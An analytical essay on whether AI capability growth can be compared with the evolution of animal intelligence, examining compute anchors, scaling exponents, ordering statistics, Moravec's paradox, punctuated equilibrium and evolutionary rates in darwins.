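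Gros uses AI scaling laws to argue that training time may have limited how big brains could get. In AI, the compute needed for training grows roughly with the square of model size, because a larger model needs more data and more computation for each piece of data. Gros reasons that if a human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. However, a brain twice as large also does about twice as much computation each second, so four times the compute would take only twice as long, or 30 years.

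The rule fails badly between distant species. A person has 100,000 times as many neurons as a bee. If learning time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and a bee had six weeks to learn, a human childhood would last more than 10,000 years. Evolution presumably supplies much of what animals would otherwise need to learn, and a lifetime total leaves out that contribution.

### The evolution anchor

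Cotra tried to include that contribution in her 2020 report. Her *evolution anchor* is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. She treated it as a soft upper limit on the computation needed to train transformative AI, reasoning that human engineers should be at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it 10% of the weight in her forecast.

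Cotra multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution by an average of 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at once and 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per animal, which gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Cotra based both the population and the FLOP/s figure on nematodes, because tiny animals are so numerous that they account for much of the total.

The arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which makes the unrounded total nearer 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The figure for each animal is more doubtful. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and even Carlsmith's lowest allowance of 100 FLOP/s per neuron would give it 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, three times Cotra's figure. Shor's central estimate for bees works out at 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which would raise the anchor to about 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP. These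 allowances may not suit nematodes, whose neurons mostly signal differently from human ones, but the anchor is imprecise if changing one input can move it by a factor of 400.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the main criticisms of the anchor, including Nuño Sempere's objection that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to rerun evolution. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a rerun would also have to simulate the environment.

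How much computation the environment adds depends entirely on the detail required. Ahuja and Schmidt took two of Sempere's examples and calculated their totals over a billion years. A computer powerful enough for the game Minecraft would add 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and one used to simulate the atmosphere would add 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible beside the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for the nervous systems. But one copy of Minecraft would be too small for 10<sup>21</sup> animals. If every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface had its own graphics card running at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, the environment would need about half as much computation as the nervous systems. If every worm had a card running at 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, the total would rise to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the simplest environment that would be sufficient, then gave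 up.

Sempere's objection matters a lot for setting an upper limit but somewhat less for comparing trajectories, because AI estimates leave out something similar. A language model's training compute doesn't include the work of the people who wrote its training text.

Ege Erdil avoided deciding what to simulate by starting from energy. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the sun each year. *Landauer's principle* sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at the temperature of space this energy would allow 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the figure because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems waste energy, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than space. He arrived at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

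Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's principle was too generous a starting point. They replaced it with the energy that a human brain, or a whole human body, uses for each FLOP the brain is estimated to perform. They argue that this should still give an upper limit, because the average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule used by a person. Their upper limits are 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the brain and about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the body, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

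These limits don't follow from the method as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP from each joule. At that rate, the 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules of sunlight absorbed over a billion years would give 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, about three million times their limit. The figure for the body is too low by nearly the same factor, so their model probably includes a further reduction, perhaps for energy that never reaches an animal. That reduction would account for most of the difference from Erdil. They posted the summary as an unpolished draft, so it is best to treat their limits as provisional.

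| Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses from brain and body energy | 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limits | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Cotra's method with Shor's figure per neuron | 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> |
| Erdil | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Simulating every molecule, by the blogger Meandering Moose | 10<sup>60</sup> |

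The anchor may also be too low because evolution on Earth was lucky. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it fails to evolve on nearly all similar planets. Erdil estimated that allowing for this could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million, or not at all if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years.

For comparing trajectories, the anchor's size is a smaller problem than Cotra's assumption of a constant population of unchanging brains. Under that assumption, cumulative computation grows in proportion to time, so plotting animal abilities against it is equivalent to plotting them against elapsed time. An ability that appeared 500 million years ago, 100 million years after the first neurons, would have taken a sixth of the total computation to date. Everything since then would fit within a sixfold increase, whereas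 training compute rose about 40-million-fold between AlexNet and GPT-4.

### Selection pressure

Biologists measure selection on a trait by its *selection gradient*, which is how much an animal's relative success in reproducing rises for each unit of the trait, with other traits held constant. The *Lande equation*, named after the biologist Russell Lande, relates this to evolution:

change in the average trait per generation = genetic variance × selection gradient

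Genetic variance is the part of the variation between individuals that comes from inherited differences. Suppose a field study of one bird species finds that individuals with brains one standard deviation larger than average leave 10% more offspring, a selection gradient of 0.1. If half of the variation in brain size is genetic, the average brain should grow by 0.05 standard deviations per generation.

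This rate can't be extrapolated backwards or forwards over millions of years, because selection weakens or reverses as conditions change. After only 1,000 generations, the average would have moved by an unrealistic 50 standard deviations. If brain size grew by 10 standard deviations over a million generations, the average selection gradient was only 0.00002, assuming constant genetic variance. That is a 0.002% difference in the number of offspring, which no field study could detect. Genetic variance also changes over time, since selection uses it up and mutation replaces it.

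A fossil series also can't show whether selection was weak or was strong but kept changing direction. Strong selection may even leave no trace. If animals with unusually large brains starve and those with unusually small brains get eaten, brain size strongly affects survival, but the gradient at the average is zero and the average doesn't change. McCaslin's "selection pressure" could mean either the strength of selection or its direction, and only the direction enters the Lande equation.

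Brains can also evolve to be larger without selection for intelligence. When two traits share genes, selection on one changes the other, so selection for larger bodies may have produced larger brains as a side effect. The close relationship between body mass and neuron count makes this hard to rule out. Breeding experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the experimenter decides which animals reproduce. In the guppy experiment, selecting for brain size changed the number of neurons in the same direction. This shows that brains can respond to selection, but not how strongly natural selection favored larger brains in the past.

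### Research effort

Research effort is easier to measure, but the scaling exponent can vary widely depending on the measure used. Imagine a laboratory that over several years quadruples its staff, spends 30 times as much and uses 1,000 times as much compute for experiments, while its models' scores rise tenfold. The scaling exponent is 1.7 if effort is measured by headcount, 0.68 if by spending and 0.33 if by experimental compute.

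Measuring research effort by headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher and leaves out research done by AI systems. Spending covers more of the inputs, but it rises with salaries even if nobody does more research. Experimental compute measures how many ideas a laboratory can test, though companies rarely publish it. In comments that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Carl Shulman argued that better algorithms mostly follow soon after better hardware. If he is right, experimental compute may be the best of the three measures, but it would also rise along with training compute, and a researcher could hardly tell the effects of the two apart.

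Pairing any of these with selection pressure isn't justified, because a selection gradient describes which variants do better and by how much, while research effort describes how much searching people do. The number of variants that evolution tried, which depends on population size, mutation and the number of generations, would be a closer match for research effort. In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin made the related suggestion of estimating how many brain designs evolution could have explored and what it would take to search them. Neither she nor Ahuja and Schmidt put a number on it.

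### How errors change the exponent

Random errors in a scaling variable make its exponent look smaller than it is. If V is the real variance of the variable between species, on a logarithmic scale, and E is the variance of the errors, then on average:

observed slope = true slope × V/(V + E)

Suppose V is 1.44, so a typical species differs from the average by a factor of about 16, and E is 1, so a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio V/(V + E) is then 1.44/2.44, or 0.59, and a true exponent of 0.5 appears as about 0.3. Adding more species with equally poor estimates narrows the uncertainty around 0.3 without moving the result closer to 0.5. Random errors in the test scores are less harmful because they scatter the points without flattening the line on average.

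Measurement error can make two identical trajectories look different. Training compute varies widely between AI models, and researchers know it quite well for many of them. If the true variance V is 4 and the error variance E is 0.04, a true exponent of 0.5 would be estimated as about 0.495. A researcher who found 0.3 for animals and 0.495 for AI might report a mismatch that came entirely from errors in the animal measurements.

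Dividing the observed slope by V/(V + E) corrects it, but this requires a good estimate of E. In the example above, the researcher would see only the combined variance of 2.44. If E could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, an observed slope of 0.3 is consistent with a true slope between 0.38 and 0.78.

A calibration error that multiplies every species' estimate by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If Carlsmith's allowance for each signal is 100 times too high for bees, cats and people alike, every point moves the same distance along the logarithmic axis. His wide range is therefore less of a problem for comparing exponents than for asking which animal a particular AI model has caught up with. But if the estimates are too high for mammals and right for insects, the slope changes.

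AI scaling exponents are uncertain too, even though model size can be measured exactly. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla language model fitted an equation for how prediction error falls as parameters and training data increase, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the equation to data points recovered from a published chart and got 0.35 and 0.37. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

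Using 100 times as much data would cut the data-dependent part of the error to 27% of its former size with the original exponents, and to about 19% with the new ones. These exponents describe how well a model predicts text, so a researcher would still need to establish how prediction relates to any ability that an animal might share.

Later in 2024, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian and colleagues, examined a larger disagreement. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, while the Chinchilla study had found a power of about 0.5. Porian and colleagues reproduced the higher figure, then removed most of the gap by counting the computation in the model's last layer, shortening the initial phase of training for small models, and tuning the training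 settings separately for each model size.

Doubling a model's size takes about 4.6 times as much compute under DeepMind's original equation, 3.9 times under the corrected one and 2.6 times under Kaplan's. These differences also affect arguments about brains, such as Gros's.

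## Comparing the order, shape and speed of the two trajectories

Once a researcher has the scores and scaling variables, they must decide what counts as agreement between two trajectories. Comparing order first makes sense because it requires the least data.

### Measuring agreement in order

*Kendall's tau* measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. A researcher takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both orderings put the same item first. Then:

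tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed orderings, and 0 on average for random orderings. If animals gained three abilities in the order A, B, C and AI gained them in the order A, C, B, two of the three pairs of abilities are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

For a fuller example, take eight of the abilities that Bennett assigns to branching points on the human line. He gives few absolute dates, but tau needs only an order. The AI dates below use a low pass mark, an early machine that clearly did a simple version of the thing:

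- **Steering:** W. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of 1949 drove towards a light. He described them in *An Imitation of Life* (1950).
- **Associative learning:** Walter's *A Machine That Learns* (1951) describes a circuit that learned to link two signals, as Pavlov's dogs did.
- **Simulating choices:** Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, tried out sequences of moves before choosing one.
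- **Map-based navigation:** Shakey, a wheeled robot, planned routes across a stored map. Nils Nilsson described it in 1969.
- **Learning from omission:** Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning gave programs a way to learn when an expected reward fails to arrive. Bennett makes the same connection.
- **Counterfactual learning:** In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which Bennett cites, Andrychowicz and colleagues had a robot arm that missed its target learn as if the place it reached had been the target.
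- **Language:** GPT-2 produced coherent long passages in February 2019, according to Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*.
- **Theory of mind:** Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of tests about other people's false beliefs in 2023.

| Ability | Bennett's branching point | Biological rank | AI year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians | 1 | 1949 |
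| Associative learning | Early bilaterians | 1 | 1951 |
| Map-based navigation | Early vertebrates | 2 | 1969 |
| Learning from omission | Early vertebrates | 2 | 1988 |
| Simulating choices | Early mammals | 3 | 1959 |
| Counterfactual learning | Early mammals | 3 | 2017 |
| Theory of mind | Early primates | 4 | 2023 |
| Language | Early humans | 5 | 2019 |

Eight abilities make 28 pairs. Three pairs share a branching point, so they have no biological order. Of the other 25 pairs, 22 have the same order in both trajectories and three are reversed. In the reversed pairs, machines simulated choices before they navigated by map and before they learned from omission, and they wrote fluently before they passed tests of theory of mind. Tau is therefore (22 − 3)/28, or 0.68. Because the tied pairs can't agree, the highest possible value is 25/28, or 0.89. Leaving out the tied pairs gives 19/25,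 or 0.76, which is easier to interpret.

A single debatable date can change the result a lot. Bennett equates simulating with *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a learner uses a model of the world to try out actions before taking them. Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers, so it didn't have to learn a model, whereas Sutton's Dyna system of 1990 learned its own. If Dyna is the first example, only one pair disagrees and the score rises to 0.92. The remaining disagreement may come from a difference between the tests. Kosinski's questions were written stories, which a program can't answer without language, while the apes and monkeys in Bennett's review took tests that needed no words.

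The biological ranking is just as debatable. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose five transitions in how information flows through nervous systems:

| Type of nervous system | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra | Habituation, sensitization, simple associative learning |
| Centralized | Flatworm | Combining several senses, learning from context |
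| Recurrent (output feeds back into earlier stages) | Insects | Working memory, selective attention, simple prediction of an action's results |
| Laminated (interacting parallel loops) | Vertebrates, cephalopods | Prediction over several timescales |
| Reflective (can reorganise its own flow of control) | Humans | Symbolic language, mental programs |

This scheme allows associative learning in animals with no brain, before the centralized steering that Bennett describes. In the eight-ability example, that breaks the tie between learning and steering. Walter built his steering machine before his learning machine, so the animal and AI orders disagree on this pair, and the original 0.76 falls to 18/26, or 0.69.

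Barron and colleagues would probably object to this comparison. They argue that a transition changes what a lineage can evolve later but may give it no new ability at the time. They call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive" and picture them as a tree. Insects are not ancestors of vertebrates, so the dates of the recurrent and laminated stages do not fall on one line of descent. They also review rival schemes, such as Daniel Dennett's, which starts with creatures that adapt only by natural selection, followed by those that learn by conditioning, those that model the world internally, and those that use language. Researchers who choose between these schemes after seeing the AI dates could easily pick the one that fits those dates best.

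### Agreement that prerequisites produce

The score of 0.76 is high, but much of it may come from the tasks themselves. If simple abilities are prerequisites of complex ones, as subtraction is for long division, then any two learners will gain them in a similar order, even if they have nothing else in common.

Language models show this effect. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks performance on a suite of simple tasks during training. It finds that models from different families learn skills in a consistent order, and that they learn tasks combining several skills after the individual skills. Natural selection played no part in this order, so a similar pattern in animals would not show that evolution and AI training have any deeper similarity.

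The fair baseline is therefore the set of orderings that respect the prerequisites, but deciding what those are is difficult. Bennett (2021) makes the strongest claim in *Five Breakthroughs*, arguing that each of five breakthroughs in brain evolution was possible only because of the one before. In order, they are steering, reinforcement learning, simulating, modelling minds and speaking. If every learner had to follow the same sequence, only one order would be possible. Every AI history would then score 1 once ties were left out, and the comparison would provide no information.

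AI systems have already shown some abilities without the earlier ones that Bennett says they require. Samuel's checkers program simulated moves without a map of any space, and GPT-2 wrote fluently four years before GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's theory-of-mind tests. Bennett's requirements seem to describe how evolution built new brain circuits on top of old ones, and engineers need not follow the same order.

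A weaker assumption is that nobody would have built machines with the other six abilities before machines that steer and learn associations. Then 12 of the 25 pairs agree automatically, and shuffling the remaining six abilities gives an average score of 0.48. Counting all the permitted orderings shows how much this matters:

| Assumption | Average score by chance | Orderings that score at least 0.76 | Orderings that score at least 0.92 |
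|---|---|---|---|
| No prerequisites | 0 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Steering and associative learning come first | 0.48 | 13% | 2.2% |
| Bennett's full chain | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A score of 0.76 would be strong evidence of a shared order if no ability were a prerequisite for another. But when just two abilities are fixed at the start, about one in eight possible orderings scores at least that high. Eight abilities are probably too few to establish whether the order is shared, and researchers should list the prerequisites before they look up any AI dates.

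### Moravec's paradox in late 2026

The positive score seems to contradict *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that chess and mathematics are easier to engineer than skills people find easy, such as seeing and walking. In 1988, Moravec explained that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, while abstract thinking arose only recently. If he was right, machines should gain the oldest abilities last.

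Most of the contradiction comes from how well a machine must perform an ability before it counts. The eight-ability example dates each ability by its first crude version, such as Walter's 1949 tortoise, which steered towards a light but could not have found its way across a field as an animal does. Moravec was concerned with matching animals and people, and by that standard many of the abilities that evolved early are among the last to appear in AI.

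AI in late 2026 is a good test because its mathematics is so strong. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Nearly every adult can make a bed, but few could have contributed to either result.

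Robots still make beds unreliably. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the Californian company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing the whole task in 56% of trials. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It moved on wheels, which avoids the evolutionarily older problem of walking.

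Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, lists other tasks that experts consider exceptionally hard for robots, such as turning a sock inside out, fitting a key into a lock, scrubbing grease off a pan and spreading peanut butter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that humanoid robots need human-like manipulation to make economic sense, and that their supporters agree.

This is good evidence for the paradox, but it covers only one side of the comparison. The headline of Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) contrasts those feats with doing the laundry. Whole-body movement evolved long before skilled use of the hands. Bennett attributes planned movements, such as grasping an object in view, to the motor cortex of placental mammals, and he cites work that places special grasping mechanisms in primates. Robots therefore seem to be acquiring movement skills in the same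 order as animals, with running ahead of handling objects, and mathematics is the ability that doesn't fit the animal order.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* attacks the idea more directly, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody discusses them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few researchers work on them. Leaving out both groups makes the paradox look true, because the remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other.

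This is a serious objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against a list such as Bennett's, because he chose abilities for their place in evolution rather than their interest to AI researchers. A fair test would take such a list, set animal-level pass marks in advance, and check whether tau is negative.

The essay's other main example is vision, which AI researchers used to cite as a hard problem. Object recognition then improved dramatically in 2012 and 2013, because graphics chips made it practical to use ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. AI can therefore struggle for decades with a skill that evolved long ago and then improve at it quickly. The essay also claims that open-ended reasoning, including scientific research, remains unsolved. The 2026 proofs weaken that claim for mathematics, although they fit the essay's suggestion that AI does best where its answers can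 be checked.

Training data may explain the robots' difficulties better than evolutionary age does. Language models had a vast supply of text, while nobody had recorded hand movements on a similar scale. Figure's model completed 56% of trials when the company included its dataset of human behaviour in training, and 9% when it left the dataset out. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that every leading company working on household and complex industrial tasks starts from a model with broad pretraining. If more data closes the gap within a few years, the paradox will have reflected how easy the data was to collect rather than how long evolution took to refine each skill.

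One new benchmark could distinguish between these explanations because it tests the same models that do well at mathematics. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), leading language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. If a model improves with so little practice, that would be evidence against the idea that movement needs anything like evolution's long preparation.

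### Scoring Moravec's forecast

Moravec also made a forecast that assumes machines will follow the animal order. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article in Scientific American, he expected general-purpose robots to reach the level of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He tied each level to computing power and to a new kind of ability.

| Level and date | What he expected | Score in December 2026 |
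|---|---|---|
| Lizard, 2010 | Simple chores such as vacuuming and delivering packages | Mostly wrong: robot vacuum cleaners were common, but each did one job |
| Mouse, 2020 | Robots that adapt and that people can train | Wrong on date: laboratories had trainable robots, but homes did not, and trials in unfamiliar homes were still under way in 2026 |
| Monkey, 2030 | Learning by mental rehearsal in a simulated world | Not yet due, though developers already train robots in simulation |
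| Human, 2040 | Abstract reasoning and generalisation | Not yet due for robots, but software reached expert level in mathematics about 14 years early |

Moravec's dates for robots were perhaps five to ten years too early, which is respectable for a forecast made in 1999. He was more wrong about the order. He expected reasoning to arrive last, on top of perception, movement and rehearsal, but it arrived while robots were still learning physical tasks such as folding towels. His expectation is a little surprising, since his own paradox suggests that reasoning should come early. He seems to have thought that useful reasoning would have to build on a robot's understanding of the physical world.

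Computing power doesn't explain the delay. Moravec put the human level at 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Nvidia's H100, a single chip launched in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision FLOP/s. Instructions and floating-point operations are not quite equivalent, but the hardware arrived nearly two decades before he expected human-level robots.

### Why curves are easy to match

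Comparing the shapes of the two trajectories requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, which comparing their order does not. Suppose we know only that each of four successive models did better on a test than the one before. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Plotted against evenly spaced dates, the first set makes a straight line and the second curves sharply upwards. Someone could therefore make the AI curve look more like the animal curve by choosing whichever set of scores matches it better.

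Stretching the time axis causes a similar problem even when the scores are sound. Imagine that animals scored 10, 20, 40 and 80 on planning at 600, 500, 300 and 100 million years ago, and that AI systems reached the same scores in 2000, 2010, 2012 and 2020. A researcher can make the two curves coincide by lining up 600 million years ago with 2000, 500 million years ago with 2010, and so on.

Stretching and compressing time can perfectly match any two curves that rise continuously between the same lowest and highest scores. If f(t) is the animal score at time t and g(s) is the AI score at time s, the researcher pairs each t with an s for which g(s) = f(t). Such an s always exists, so the match is guaranteed before anyone collects data. *Dynamic time warping*, a standard method for aligning speech recordings, stretches time in this flexible way. It is useful for recognising a word that two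 people say at different speeds because different words have different sounds, but curves that only rise have no comparable features to tell them apart.

Restricting the stretch makes the match testable again. If one million years of evolution always corresponds to the same amount of AI time, the first two points in the example set the rate at one year of AI development per 10 million years of evolution. At that rate, AI should reach the score of 40, which animals reached 200 million years later, in 2030. AI reached it in 2012, so the match fails.

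A less strict option allows any stretching of time, as long as it is the same for every ability. Suppose animals scored 10 on planning when they scored 20 on memory, but AI scored 30 on planning when it scored 20 on memory. No stretching of time can reconcile these results, because it moves both scores together. This version ignores speed and tests whether the abilities rise in the same relation to one another. Existing data could probably support nothing stricter, and even this test requires animals and machines to share a scale on each task.

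### AI history as punctuated equilibrium

Some researchers look for a pattern in the curve instead of matching it point by point. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of *punctuated equilibrium* in 1972 to explain the forms of fossil species. It holds that species change little for long periods, then quickly in short bursts. Baciak and colleagues argue that AI has developed in the same way. They divide its history into five eras, and the latest era into four epochs. The breaks between eras are the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the collapse of expert systems around 1986, the AlexNet image classifier of 2012, and the 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models.

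Baciak and colleagues take their main numerical evidence from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 16 points a year afterwards. They say this is precisely the pattern that punctuated equilibrium predicts.

The index does not show the pattern the theory predicts, which is stability, then a burst, then stability again. It shows steady growth followed by faster growth. Even the slower rate of 8 points a year was too fast to count as stability. At about 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, it meant a doubling every seven and a half months. The paper also does not rule out a smoothly accelerating curve, which would look like two straight lines with a bend between them. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with other models suggests another explanation, that a new type of model with a steeper trend took the lead.

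Several of the bursts are not changes in ability. Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's release was mainly a new way of packaging an existing kind of model. They describe another turning point, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, partly by the $589 billion loss in market value it caused. Their formal test detects a burst when the mix of AI systems in use changes faster than a threshold, but they leave the full calibration to future work.

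Baciak and Cellucci (2026) admit in *The Institutional Scaling Law* that the choice of breaks is also retrospective. The first four eras last 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the epochs since 2017 last two or three years each. This might mean that bursts are becoming more frequent, or equally that people remember recent events in more detail. Archaeologists have the same difficulty with stone tools. *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that whether a record of tools looks punctuated depends on timescale and resolution, and that researchers have found smaller bursts inside periods that had looked stable.

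Even if AI capabilities really do advance in bursts, that would be weak evidence that their growth resembles the evolution of intelligence. Barron and colleagues write that the evolutionary transitions they describe need not be sudden, and that the effects of a transition may appear only in later descendants.

### Measuring speed in darwins

Biologists often measure how quickly a trait evolves in *darwins*. One darwin is a change of one unit in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years:

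rate in darwins = (ln x<sub>2</sub> − ln x<sub>1</sub>) / time in millions of years

The logarithm makes the rate depend on proportional change, so a mouse lineage and an elephant lineage that both double in size over the same period change at the same rate. If the brains of human ancestors grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 3 million years, the rate is ln(3)/3, or about 0.37 darwins.

The endpoints are reasonable. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the fossil Lucy, lived around 3 million years ago and had an average brain volume close to 450 cubic centimetres, and a commonly cited average for people today is 1,350. The few measurable skulls of Lucy's species range from roughly 400 to 550, and starting from those figures gives rates from 0.41 down to 0.30. Human ancestors' bodies grew too, so not all of the increase reflects selection on the brain.

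This rate can't be compared directly with a rate over a much shorter period. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that measured rates of evolution fall steeply as the measurement interval lengthens. Selection experiments lasting a few years gave typical rates of around 59,000 darwins, while fossil series spanning millions of years gave about 0.08.

Measured rates of evolution fall over longer intervals partly because traits reverse direction. Suppose that a bird's beak grows by 5% in a wet year and shrinks back in a dry one. Over a single year the rate is about 49,000 darwins. If the beak is 5% larger after 1,000 years, the rate is 49 darwins, although the bird has been changing just as quickly throughout. Rates also fall because bodies can change only so far before they stop working, while the time that the change is divided by can grow without limit. *An integrated model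 of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* points out the exception that a trait moving steadily in one direction has the same rate over any interval.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, dealt with this problem when he asked whether technology changes faster than animals' bodies. He collected 573 rates for human artefacts, such as the widths of stone points, the thickness of pots and the lengths of longhouses, and 503 rates for animals. He plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its time interval and fitted one line for technology and another for animals, adjusting for the fact that some studies supplied many more rates than others. He could then compare the rates for technology and animals at the same interval.

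| Interval | Animals, darwins | Technology, darwins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Technology changed faster than animals did, but by much less than rates measured over different intervals suggest. On Perreault's lines, technology measured over 10 years changes at about 5,500 darwins and animals measured over a million years change at about 0.25, a ratio of more than 20,000. Most of that ratio comes from the difference in intervals. Comparing AI over a few years with evolution over millions could exaggerate the difference in speed in the same way.

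Human brains grew at a fairly ordinary pace if most of the traits in Perreault's animal data are lengths, as the artefact measurements are. Perreault's line gives a typical animal rate of about 0.11 darwins over 3 million years. The brain's volume grew at 0.37 darwins, more than three times that rate, but tripling a volume increases its length by only 44%. Measured as a length, the brain grew at 0.12 darwins.

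That conversion shows why the ratio of AI progress to brain growth has no clear meaning. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 2.3 million darwins. This is 6 million times the rate for brain volume but 19 million times the rate for brain length, even though the brain and the AI models are the same in both comparisons. The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, while brain volume measures the size of an organ. To compare them, a researcher would need to know how much doubling an animal's brain size would lengthen the tasks it can complete, and nobody has measured this. Comparing brain growth with the growth of models' parameter counts would at least compare two measures of size.

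Dates for the same ability are a better basis for comparing speed. Bennett places steering about 600 million years ago and ties map-based navigation to early vertebrates, whose oldest fossils are roughly 520 million years old, so animals took about 80 million years to get from one to the other. Machines took 20 years in the eight-ability example, which is about 4 million times faster. Animals then took about 520 million years to get from map-based navigation to language, and machines took 50, which is about 10 million times faster. If steering arose 560 million years ago instead, the first ratio drops to 2 million. The second ratio is therefore about 2.5 to 5 times the first, even with a pass mark low enough to count a robot tortoise.

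## Whether later evolution can be used to forecast AI

Even if the early trajectories matched on far more than eight abilities, with the prerequisites listed in advance, a forecaster projecting the rest of animal history onto AI would have to assume that whatever produced the match will keep operating. For example, girls and boys grow at much the same rate until around the age of ten, but extrapolating from that would give wrong predictions for the next few years because they start puberty at different ages.

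The premise that the same cause also governs later abilities affects the forecast about as much as the match does. A forecaster might start with a 30% chance that some common cause orders abilities in both animals and AI. She thinks such a cause would produce a good match 90% of the time, and that prerequisites alone would produce one 13% of the time, as in the eight-ability example with two abilities fixed at the start. Seeing the match raises her 30% to 75%. If she thinks the cause, assuming it exists, has a 50% chance of also governing the later abilities she wants to forecast, her probability that a common cause orders those abilities is about 37%.

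How long a match between animal evolution and AI progress will continue depends on what caused it. If it arose because some abilities are prerequisites for others, it will extend only to abilities that have prerequisites, and their order can be guessed without the fossil record. For example, planning for a month presumably comes after planning for an hour. If the match arose because resources grew, it will last as long as extra neurons and extra compute keep bringing the same abilities. If it was a coincidence, it can't be used to forecast AI.

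People have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as the chimpanzee's 28 billion, and the brains of human ancestors grew at a fairly ordinary pace. Someone who knew the whole animal record up to the last common ancestor of the two species would probably have predicted a somewhat cleverer ape. Extrapolating from evolution's earlier record would therefore have missed its most important later development, so it is a doubtful way to forecast AI, which develops by a different process.

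### Search process, mind and effects

Arguments from evolution to AI mix up three levels, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

| Level | Evolution | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search process | Natural selection among genomes | Researchers choosing designs, then training |
| Resulting mind | An animal's brain and what it can learn | A trained model |
| Effects | Population, tools, cities | Economic output, scientific results |

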